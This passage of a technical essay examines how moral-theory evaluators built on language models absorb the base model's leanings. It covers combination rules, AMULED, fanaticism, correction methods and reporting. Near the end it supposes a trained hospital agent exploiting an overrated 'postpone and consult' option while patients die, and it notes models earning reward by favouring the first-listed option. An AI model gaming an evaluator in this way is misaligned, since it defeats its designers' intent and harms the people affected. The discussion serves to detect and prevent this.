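A voting rule uses only each theory's verdict, so contamination has no effect on the result until it changes a verdict. When it does, all of that theory's credence moves to the new verdict at once.

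Newberry and Ord give an example that shows how abrupt this can be. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and divides her credence between four views:

- With a credence of 0.4, only human welfare matters, and she should have the pork pie.
- With a credence of 0.3, the welfare of vertebrates matters too, and she should have the linguine.
- With a credence of 0.1, the welfare of all animals matters, and she should have the curry.
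- With a credence of 0.2, eating pork is forbidden, and either of the other dishes is permissible.

One simple rule is to pick the option most likely to be permissible. The linguine has a 0.5 probability of being permissible, the pork pie 0.4 and the curry 0.3, so the rule picks the linguine. If the evaluator for the second view comes from a base model biased against harm to any animal, it could score the linguine only barely above the curry, and the rule would still pick the linguine. If it scored the curry higher, the curry's probability would rise to 0.6 and the linguine's would fall to 0.2, so the rule would pick the curry.

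Voting tolerates more contamination than a weighted sum in some cases. In the trolley problem with five people on the main track, using the base model described above and a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the weighted sum stops diverting the trolley when λ passes 0.4. A majority vote continues to divert it until λ reaches about 0.57. But a designer can't tell from the vote that λ is approaching that point, whereas the totals in a weighted sum shrink steadily. A designer who uses voting should therefore also keep any scores the evaluators produce.

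If an evaluator gives its theory's verdict in some cases and the base model's in others, the effective weights describe its votes on average. At a credence of 0.6 and a λ of 0.5, the utilitarian evaluator would vote for the utilitarian option in only half of the cases where the base model disagrees. Under proportional chances voting, that option would win in about 30 per cent of those cases instead of 60, if no other evaluator voted for it.

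Bargaining could make contamination harder to see, because delegates who share the base model's leanings will quickly find options they can all accept. The designer could mistake this agreement for a successful compromise. Comparing the agreed option with the answer keys would show whether each theory gives a reason to accept it.

### Dempster's rule and agreement between evaluators

AMULED, Dubey and colleagues' system of five prompted evaluators, combines the evaluators' beliefs using a method Xiao developed for readings from several sensors. The method's last step is Dempster's rule, which combines evidence from independent sources. When each source divides its belief among single actions, the rule multiplies the sources' beliefs in each action and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

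Suppose two sources each give one action a belief of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4. The products are 0.36 and 0.16, so the combined belief in the first action is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. With five sources, it is:

0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.88

This makes sense for five independent sensors, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. But five evaluators that repeat one base model's belief provide only one piece of evidence, so the combined belief should stay at 0.6.

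Even perfectly faithful evaluators would not justify 0.88. Suppose one of the five theories is true, and the action has a 0.6 probability of being right under each. The overall probability is then 0.6 whatever the credences, because it is a weighted average of five equal numbers. The theories can't be combined like readings from sensors that all measure the same thing, because they are rival accounts of what makes an action right.

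Before applying Dempster's rule, AMULED gives each evaluator a weight:

1. It measures how far each evaluator's beliefs differ from those of each of the others, using a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
2. It averages these distances for each evaluator and takes the inverse, so that an evaluator close to the rest gets a high "credibility".
3. It multiplies the credibility by a measure of how uncertain the evaluator is, which favours evaluators that spread their belief more evenly.
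4. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the beliefs.
5. It combines this average with itself four times by Dempster's rule, once for each remaining evaluator.

These weights depend only on agreement and uncertainty, not on the designer's credences. A designer therefore can't run the credence-variation test on the current version of AMULED, although Dubey and colleagues suggest that later versions could adjust the clusters' weights.

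The weighting greatly reduces the influence of an evaluator that disagrees with the others. Suppose four evaluators assign a belief of 0.3 to diverting the trolley and a fifth, the utilitarian one, assigns 0.7. Each of the four is at zero distance from the other three and at distance d from the utilitarian evaluator, so its average distance is d/4. The utilitarian evaluator is at distance d from all four, so its average distance is d and its credibility is a quarter of theirs. All five are equally uncertain, so the utilitarian evaluator's weight is 1/17, or about 0.06, compared with 0.2 under equal weighting.

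| Illustrative figures | Belief in diverting the trolley |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian evaluator | 0.70 |
| Each of the other four | 0.30 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.38 |
| Average with AMULED's weights | 0.32 |
| After Dempster's rule | 0.02 |

The utilitarian view keeps almost no influence. If the other four evaluators agree because their theories do, the designer has still lost the influence that a minority theory was supposed to have. If they agree because they all reproduce the base model's judgments, the method has discounted the only evaluator that followed its theory. Contamination brings evaluators closer together, so AMULED's weighting favors contaminated evaluators.

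Discounting an evaluator that disagrees with the rest can be reasonable, because it may have misread the situation, as GPT-4o-mini did at times in AMULED's grid task. Dubey and colleagues also found that their method generally met the tasks' goals better than a majority vote, the highest single belief or a plain average, although it changed lanes more than some alternatives. But those goals were the same for every theory, so meeting them is not evidence that each theory had its proper influence. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make some ethical tensions harder to see, and suggest tracking the influence of each moral perspective.

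*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* also relies on consensus. It pools several language models' judgements and adjusts models that differ from the result, which brought Llama considerably closer to the consensus. Using different models makes the judgements more independent than AMULED's, but it doesn't remove leanings they all share. The paper calls for better ways to judge the quality of a moral consensus, including external validation. For a per-theory evaluator, the answer key can provide that validation.

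### Fanaticism

In moral uncertainty, fanaticism is the problem of a theory with very little credence controlling the decision because it assigns enormous stakes. Szabo and colleagues define this formally. Roughly, a combination rule is fanatical if, whatever theories and options one starts with, one can add theories with low credence that settle the ranking by themselves. They prove that the credence-weighted sum is fanatical however low the added theories' credence is, because a theory can always dominate if it puts large enough gaps between the options.

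Contamination can produce the same result without any fanatical theory. Suppose that the designer of the firefighting robot gives utilitarianism a credence of 1, and that its evaluator has a λ of 0.01. If the base model prefers the right room by 9,000, the difference between the rooms is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−9,000) = −89.01

This equals the difference in the original example, where deontology had a credence of 0.01, so the robot again goes right. A contamination share of 1 per cent, which few tests could detect, is enough to override the only theory with any credence. Reward models are the most likely to cause this, since their scores have no fixed limits. A prompted persona that must answer between 0 and 1 can't produce such extreme numbers.

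Szabo and colleagues propose two rules that resist fanaticism. The first, a trimmed average, sorts the theories' scores for each option, drops scores from each end up to a chosen share of the credence, and averages the rest. Dropping up to 10 per cent at each end removes deontology from the original example, so the robot compares −1 with −2 and goes left. The second rule picks the option with the highest credence-weighted median score. It is never fanatical by their definition, but a theory with more than half of the credence determines every choice, however high the stakes are according to the other theories.

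Neither rule removes contamination, because the base model's score is part of each evaluator's score and can't be dropped separately. Trimming might make matters worse. If five theories have a credence of 0.2 each and four evaluators cluster around the base model's view, the fifth, which follows its theory, will have the highest or lowest score for many options, and trimming 20 per cent at each end would remove that score.

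Rescaling the scores would limit the influence of extreme ones, but Szabo and colleagues object that huge differences between theories can be part of the theories themselves. For example, an absolute prohibition on torture is supposed to outweigh almost any benefit. A designer who shrinks such scores has made a moral decision and should record it alongside the credences.

### Are the stated credences fictional?

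If the base model holds 0.27 of the weight but the designer's documents assign it none, the stated credences are arguably partly fictional. People disagree about how much this matters.

The argument for taking contamination seriously is that the credences are the part of a module that a designer can most easily defend and that others can inspect. If the credences come from a survey, critics can challenge the survey or propose different numbers. They can't do this with a hidden weight that isn't documented. Szabo and colleagues argue that a society is unlikely to accept agents that may ignore moral views in which it has high credence. They make this argument about fanaticism, but hidden weights raise the same concern about consent. A hidden weight can also change without anyone deciding to change it, for example when the designer replaces the base model with a newer version.

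But the base model's disposition arguably has some value as moral evidence. A language model learns from human writing, which includes many people's reactions to particular cases. Moral philosophers often treat such reactions as evidence against a theory, and a theory that approves of something nearly everyone finds monstrous may well be wrong. A module that gave some weight to the base model might therefore make better decisions than one that followed a few imperfect theories exactly.

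The related defence that the base model could restrain fanatical theories is less convincing. In the firefighting example, if the base model is indifferent between the rooms and only the deontological evaluator is contaminated, the deontological scores would still control the decision until λ passed about 0.989. By then the evaluator would hardly represent deontology. The base model can also produce extreme scores itself, as the 1 per cent example shows.

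Szabo and Modgil give a better reason not to treat stated credences as final. They imagine a robot in a burning hospital that must choose between saving a patient in the right-hand room and scarce insulin in the left. The value of the insulin depends on how long a military blockade will last, which the robot's small computer can't predict reliably. They propose multiplying the credence in utilitarianism by a factor such as 0.1 for the left room and leaving it unchanged for the right. Credences then depend on how well the system can apply each theory to each option.

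As a result, an option can win even when every theory ranks it lower. Suppose the left room scores 10 and the right room 9 under utilitarianism, while they score 2 and 1 under deontology, and each theory starts with a credence of 0.5. Both theories rank the left room higher. But after the adjustment and rescaling to a total of 1, the credence in utilitarianism for the left room is about 0.09, and the room's credence-weighted score falls to about 2.7. The right room still scores 5 and wins. Szabo and Modgil accept this violation of the Pareto principle, which they regard as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a statistical pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

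Their proposal changes the designer's credences, but each adjustment has a stated reason and a number that others can dispute, and the weight that one theory loses goes to the other theories. Contamination instead shifts that weight to the base model without a stated reason.

The same point answers the argument from moral evidence. If the base model's disposition deserves some weight, the designer should list it with its own credence, as with common-sense morality. In the first illustration, the designer could assign credences of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.16 to the three theories and 0.27 to the base model. If the theories' evaluators were faithful, the module would make the same decisions as before. The designer would then have to explain why the base model deserves as much credence as deontology, and could lower its credence if they had no good explanation. In a parliament, the base model would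 have its own delegates, who could be outvoted, instead of controlling a share of each theory's delegates.

It may be hard to choose a credence for a disposition that nobody has written down as a theory. The disposition probably overlaps with common-sense morality and parts of deontology, so listing it separately could count the same considerations twice. Both difficulties apply at least as much when its weight is hidden.

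A single credence for the base model may also be too crude, since the model might deserve some trust about everyday promises and very little about unfamiliar cases. Szabo and Modgil's method attaches a separate set of credences to each option, and it could be extended to give the base model a higher credence in the kinds of case where its judgements have proved reliable.

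## Correcting evaluators and reporting what remains

A designer who finds more contamination than they will accept can retrain the evaluator, give it a narrower job, or adjust its scores afterwards. Retraining addresses the cause, so it is usually worth trying first. Adjusting the scores or the credences takes much less work, but the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the contamination share, λ.

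### Training on conflict cases

The most direct way to correct an evaluator is to train it on conflict cases that specialists have labelled for one version of the theory. Unlike most ordinary preference data, these cases directly counter the base model's leanings. The training set still needs some ordinary cases, because an evaluator trained only on conflicts could learn to contradict common sense everywhere.

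The main demand is on the specialists' time. If, for example, three of them spend ten minutes each on a case, 500 cases take 250 hours, and the designer will have to discard the cases on which they disagree.

An and Du provide the best evidence that a few conflict cases can be enough. They trained on only 119, although a language model wrote the labels. The deontological model's score on the test cases peaked halfway through training and then fell, so the designer should choose when to stop using a separate set of cases. The first-listed act matched the deontological label in about 75 per cent of An and Du's scenarios, so a model could earn much of its reward on such data by preferring whichever option comes first.

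When the outcomes are simple enough, a formula can replace the labels. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points. The deontological reward was −3 for defecting against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.

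The two theories do not conflict in this game. Cooperating raises the joint total by 2 points whatever the other player does, and the deontological rule never forbids it. A model that always cooperates therefore maximizes both rewards, and the utilitarian model learned to do roughly that.

Tennant and colleagues then tried the models on four other games. In one of them, the players have to defect to get the highest joint total. If the opponent has just cooperated, utilitarianism requires defection and the deontological rule forbids it, so the game tests the models on conflicts between the theories, although the researchers did not present it that way. The utilitarian model still cooperated almost every time, and it followed the deontological rule as well as the deontological model did. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general bias towards cooperation, or that it could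 not take the opponent's last move into account. A larger model might have done better, but no model could have learned the difference between the theories from the training game alone.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) also used formulas to calculate the best strategies for a selfish agent and a morally motivated one in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. They then trained GPT-4o on the results. These labels don't reflect any annotator's moral leanings, but they can be produced only for situations where someone can write down the payoffs.

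A designer who has another language model grade the evaluator's reasoning during training may be replacing one model's biases with another's. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) replaced Tennant and colleagues' reward for moral actions with a reasoning score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and acknowledges that nobody had validated this judge against human moral judgments.

### Letting the model estimate only facts

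A designer can also use the language model only to estimate who is affected and by how much, then apply an explicit rule, rather than the model's moral judgement, to turn those estimates into the theory's score. This extends Ecoffet and Lehman's suggestion that classifiers could recognise what has happened while people decide how much it matters.

For act utilitarianism, the rule is a sum over everyone affected, where p is the probability of an effect and u is the change in that person's well-being:

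W(a) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Suppose a nurse has promised to spend her break with a lonely patient, but six patients on another ward are waiting for pain relief. The language model supplies the numbers in the middle columns.

| Option and effect (illustrative figures) | People | Change in well-being for each | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise: the patient has company | 1 | +4 | 1 | +4 |
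| Help the other ward: patients get relief sooner | 6 | +2 | 0.75 | +9 |
| Help the other ward: the first patient is left alone | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |

Keeping the promise scores 4 and helping the other ward scores 6, so the utilitarian verdict is to break the promise. How the base model generally evaluates promises does not directly affect the result.

A model's disposition in favour of promises can still affect the verdict indirectly, through its estimates. If the model put the probability of earlier relief below about 0.58, the verdict would be to keep the promise, and a model with a strong disposition of this kind might well estimate 0.5. It might also leave out one of the six patients. But these errors are much easier to find than a biased verdict, because a reviewer can compare each estimate with hospital records or ask someone who works on the ward. The designer can reduce the bias by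 requesting each estimate in a separate prompt that doesn't mention the promise or the choice.

This remedy needs more calls to the model and a scale for comparing one person's well-being with another's, but no training. Choosing that scale is part of choosing a version of utilitarianism.

A deontological rule needs different facts, such as who promised what and who consented, which can be easier to obtain than forecasts. Tennant and colleagues point out that their deontological reward requires only a memory of the opponent's last move, whereas the utilitarian one requires both players' payoffs. The method suits a theory with a short list of strict duties better than it suits Ross's theory, for which the designer would have to invent the formula for weighing duties that Ross declined to give.

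Virtue ethics is harder still. Whether a firefighter who enters a collapsing building is brave or reckless depends on what was worth risking and what a sensible person would have noticed. That is a moral judgement, so the designer cannot treat it as a fact for the model to report. Even an agreed list of traits would not settle the verdict, because no rule for combining them is generally accepted. If the designer asks the model which virtues an act shows, the model's base disposition still affects the verdict, but at an earlier step. Training on specialists' verdicts is probably the better remedy here.

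### Using different base models

Building each theory's evaluator on a different base model makes the evaluators' errors less alike. One reason to expect this is that Christian and colleagues traced value leanings in reward models to their base models. The improvement may be small, however, because contamination is often concentrated in one evaluator.

In the earlier example with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the base model had an effective weight of 0.27, of which the utilitarian evaluator contributed 0.20. The base model opposed the first option by 1 point, and the module wrongly rejected that option. Suppose the designer rebuilds the deontological and virtue evaluators on models that favour the first option by 1 point, without changing any λ. The total rises from −0.272 to −0.132, so the module still wrongly rejects the first option.

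Using separate base models complicates testing. If the utilitarian and deontological evaluators give different verdicts, the designer can't tell whether the theories or the base models explain the difference without also building each theory on the other's base. Leanings that all the models share, such as the high ratings for fairness that Costa and colleagues found, remain in every combination. The designer also has to maintain several models and re-estimate λ whenever one changes.

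### Subtracting the base model's score

If an evaluator returns numbers on the same scale as the base model's, the designer can rearrange the mixture equation to recover the theory's score. Let E be the evaluator's score and B the base model's. Since E = (1 − λ)W + λB:

W = (E − λB) / (1 − λ)

The table applies this with a λ of 0.4, and compares it with simply subtracting the base model's score.

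| Illustrative figures, λ = 0.4 | Base model disagrees with the theory | Base model agrees with the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Theory's score, W | +1 | +1 |
| Base model's score, B | −1 | +1 |
| Evaluator's score, E | +0.2 | +1 |
| Simple subtraction, E − B | +1.2 | 0 |
| Corrected score, (E − 0.4B) / 0.6 | +1 | +1 |

Simple subtraction fails in the last column because it treats agreement with the base model as contamination. If a utilitarian evaluator rates pointless cruelty as wrong and the base model does too, subtraction makes the evaluator appear neutral about it.

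The correction multiplies any random error in E by 1/(1 − λ). That factor is about 1.7 when λ is 0.4 and 5 when λ is 0.8, so the corrected score of a heavily contaminated evaluator can be mostly noise. When λ is 1, nothing can be recovered. The correction also multiplies errors in B by λ/(1 − λ). Averaging several runs of both models reduces this noise.

An error in λ matters only where the base model and the theory disagree. If the designer uses an estimate, λ̂, in place of the true λ, the corrected score is off by:

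(λ̂ − λ)(W − B) / (1 − λ̂)

In the disagreement column, estimating λ at 0.5 instead of 0.4 gives +1.4, and estimating it at 0.3 gives about +0.71, so both results have the right sign. Using a single λ for very different topics can cause larger errors. In the earlier example, the overall λ was 0.5, but λ was 0.9 for killing and 0.1 for the rest. With W at +1 and B at −1, using 0.5 for both gives a corrected score of −0.6 for killing, which still has the wrong sign, and +2.6 for the other cases, which is far too strong.

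The designer should check the correction on cases that weren't used to estimate λ. The designer should also apply it before any division by the standard deviation, because that division would change the scales the formula relies on. The correction can't repair an evaluator that returns only a label.

### Steering the model's activations

Researchers have tried something similar inside the model, by changing its activations to make its reasoning follow one theory more closely. Xu and Sun found that their Kantian and utilitarian steering vectors had nearly the same effect. They also subtracted one vector from the other to remove the part they shared, and the remainder accounted for only 5 to 8 per cent of each vector's squared length.

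Steering along this remaining direction worked better at high strength, but within Xu and Sun's limits for coherence and accuracy, it achieved only 25% to 40% of the effect of a written instruction. At its natural strength it achieved about 10%, no more than a random vector of comparable size. Random vectors lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one, so a designer who disturbs a model's activations could mistake general disruption for a shift towards deontology. These scores, too, measured reasoning rather than verdicts on conflict cases.

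*Where Paths Split* reports much finer control. Its method adjusts a model's activations to match requested weights for utilitarianism and deontology. With one Llama model, the measured share of utilitarianism stayed within about 5 percentage points of the requested weight. But this share is the probability that the model will name utilitarianism rather than deontology after the words "From a". The method also uses the names of the theories to decide which parts of the network to change, so success at changing the names is weak evidence that it changes anything else. People who checked 100 justifications from each of two models judged that 81 per cent from one and 85 per cent from the other fitted the theory named. The study used everyday disputes and did not check whether the verdicts were the ones each theory implies.

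*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) tested conflict cases, but only ten pairs. Each pair had two questions about the same situation, one framed in terms of a rule and the other in terms of outcomes, with opposite correct answers. Steering raised a Qwen model's score on the rule questions from 4 to 7 out of 10 and left its score on the outcome questions at 8. If each of the three changes had been equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, all three would be improvements one time in eight.

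The steering also made the model more likely to answer "acceptable" in all four groups of questions in a larger test, so it may have just made the model more permissive. Shi argues that greater permissiveness would also have changed the answers about outcomes, but suggests that the model was too confident in those answers for steering to change them. Shi claims only that the model is sensitive to how a question is framed, not that it has adopted a moral theory. For now, activation steering is a research method, and designers cannot rely on it to correct an evaluator.

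### Reweighting the credences

The designer can instead leave the evaluators as they are and give more credence to the theories that lose the most influence. This means dividing each credence by 1 − λ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

| Illustrative figures | Stated credence | λ | Adjusted credence | Effective weight after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.588 | 0.353 |
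| Deontology | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.235 | 0.212 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.176 | 0.141 |
| Base model | none | – | none | 0.294 |

The adjustment restores the theories to their intended ratio of 5 to 3 to 2. It also raises the base model's weight from 0.27 to 0.29, because it relies more heavily on the most contaminated evaluator.

The remedy therefore helps only when the base model scores the options almost equally. In the earlier choice, if the base model scores both options the same, the total changes from −0.002 to +0.113 and the module makes the right decision. If the base model scores the first option 1 point lower, the total is −0.181 and the decision is still wrong.

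Reweighting is in effect half of the subtraction method. Correcting all three evaluators by subtraction and then applying the stated credences gives:

0.833E₁ + 0.333E₂ + 0.25E₃ − 0.417B

The first three weights have the same proportions as the adjusted credences. Reweighting leaves out the last term, the one that removes the base model's influence, so subtraction is better when the designer has base-model scores on the same scale. Reweighting needs only the estimates of λ. In a vote, reweighting can't correct a verdict that contamination has reversed, and would give the wrong verdict more support. A designer who reweights should also publish the original credences, or readers will mistake the technical adjustment for a moral opinion.

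### Testing again after training an agent

An evaluator that passes its tests can still fail when a designer uses its scores to train an agent. The people who write the answer key choose the test cases, but the agent looks for any option that scores well, including those the evaluator overrates.

The more options an evaluator scores, the more it tends to overrate the one it scores highest. Suppose that all the options are equally good and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the evaluator will overrate the highest-scoring of 10 options by about 1.5 points, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2.

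Contamination steers the agent's search for high-scoring actions toward those the base model favours. If the base model favours caution, a hospital agent might learn that postponing a decision and consulting the family scores well in almost every emergency, even under a "utilitarian" evaluator and even when people die because of the delay. The answer key may contain no cases about postponing, so testing the evaluator against it might not reveal the error.

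The designer should therefore take a random sample of the options that the trained agent chooses and others that scored nearly as well. Specialists label the sample without seeing the scores, and the designer recalculates accuracy and λ. If the results are worse than before, the designer can add the new cases to the evaluator's training set. The agent then needs retraining too, and will find new options, so the process may take several rounds. The final test requires a fresh sample.

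Evaluators and the agents trained on them need separate tests. Tennant and colleagues calculated their utilitarian reward exactly, but the agent they trained with it violated utilitarianism in another game. The agent's behaviour also changed when they swapped the meanings of the two action labels used in training, which suggests that it had partly learned to favour a label.

### What to report

Anyone deciding whether to trust a module needs enough information to repeat the calculations. A report should include:

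- the version of each theory, its stated credence, and the name and version of each base model
- who wrote the answer key, whether they used a language model, and how many cases they dropped because of disagreement
- the cross-scoring table, with results for conflict cases given separately, and the no-theory baselines
- the estimates of λ and of random error for each evaluator, with intervals, and by topic where there are enough cases
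- the effective weights, including the base model's
- any corrections, with results before and after on cases that played no part in the estimates
- results on the options that a trained agent seeks out, if the scores train one

The rule for accepting a module should depend on how many decisions would change if the evaluators were faithful, because a module with a high λ may still be usable. An evaluator with a λ of 0.4 may do little harm in scheduling appointments, where the theories and the base model nearly always agree, but a great deal of harm in deciding who gets a ventilator.

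To apply such a rule, the designer takes a random sample of decisions from the intended use, not from the conflict cases. Specialists supply the scores that each theory implies, in the form the module uses. The designer then runs the combination rule twice, once with the specialists' scores and once with the evaluators', and counts the decisions that differ. The module passes if the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate of changed decisions is below a threshold set in advance.

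If the threshold is 5 per cent, for example, the module passes with up to 8 changes in a sample of 300 decisions. If there are no changes, the sample needs at least 59 decisions to pass. The designer can't count a case as a pass if the theories leave it open or specialists disagree about it, and should report the number of such cases.

A simple count gives every changed decision equal weight, so decisions that could lead to a death need a separate, stricter threshold. Evaluators can also pass because their errors cancel out at the stated credences. If anyone may later change the credences, the designer should repeat the count across the whole permitted range, which requires no new labels. A module that fails overall can still be useful for the kinds of decision it passes when tested on them separately, provided a person makes the others.
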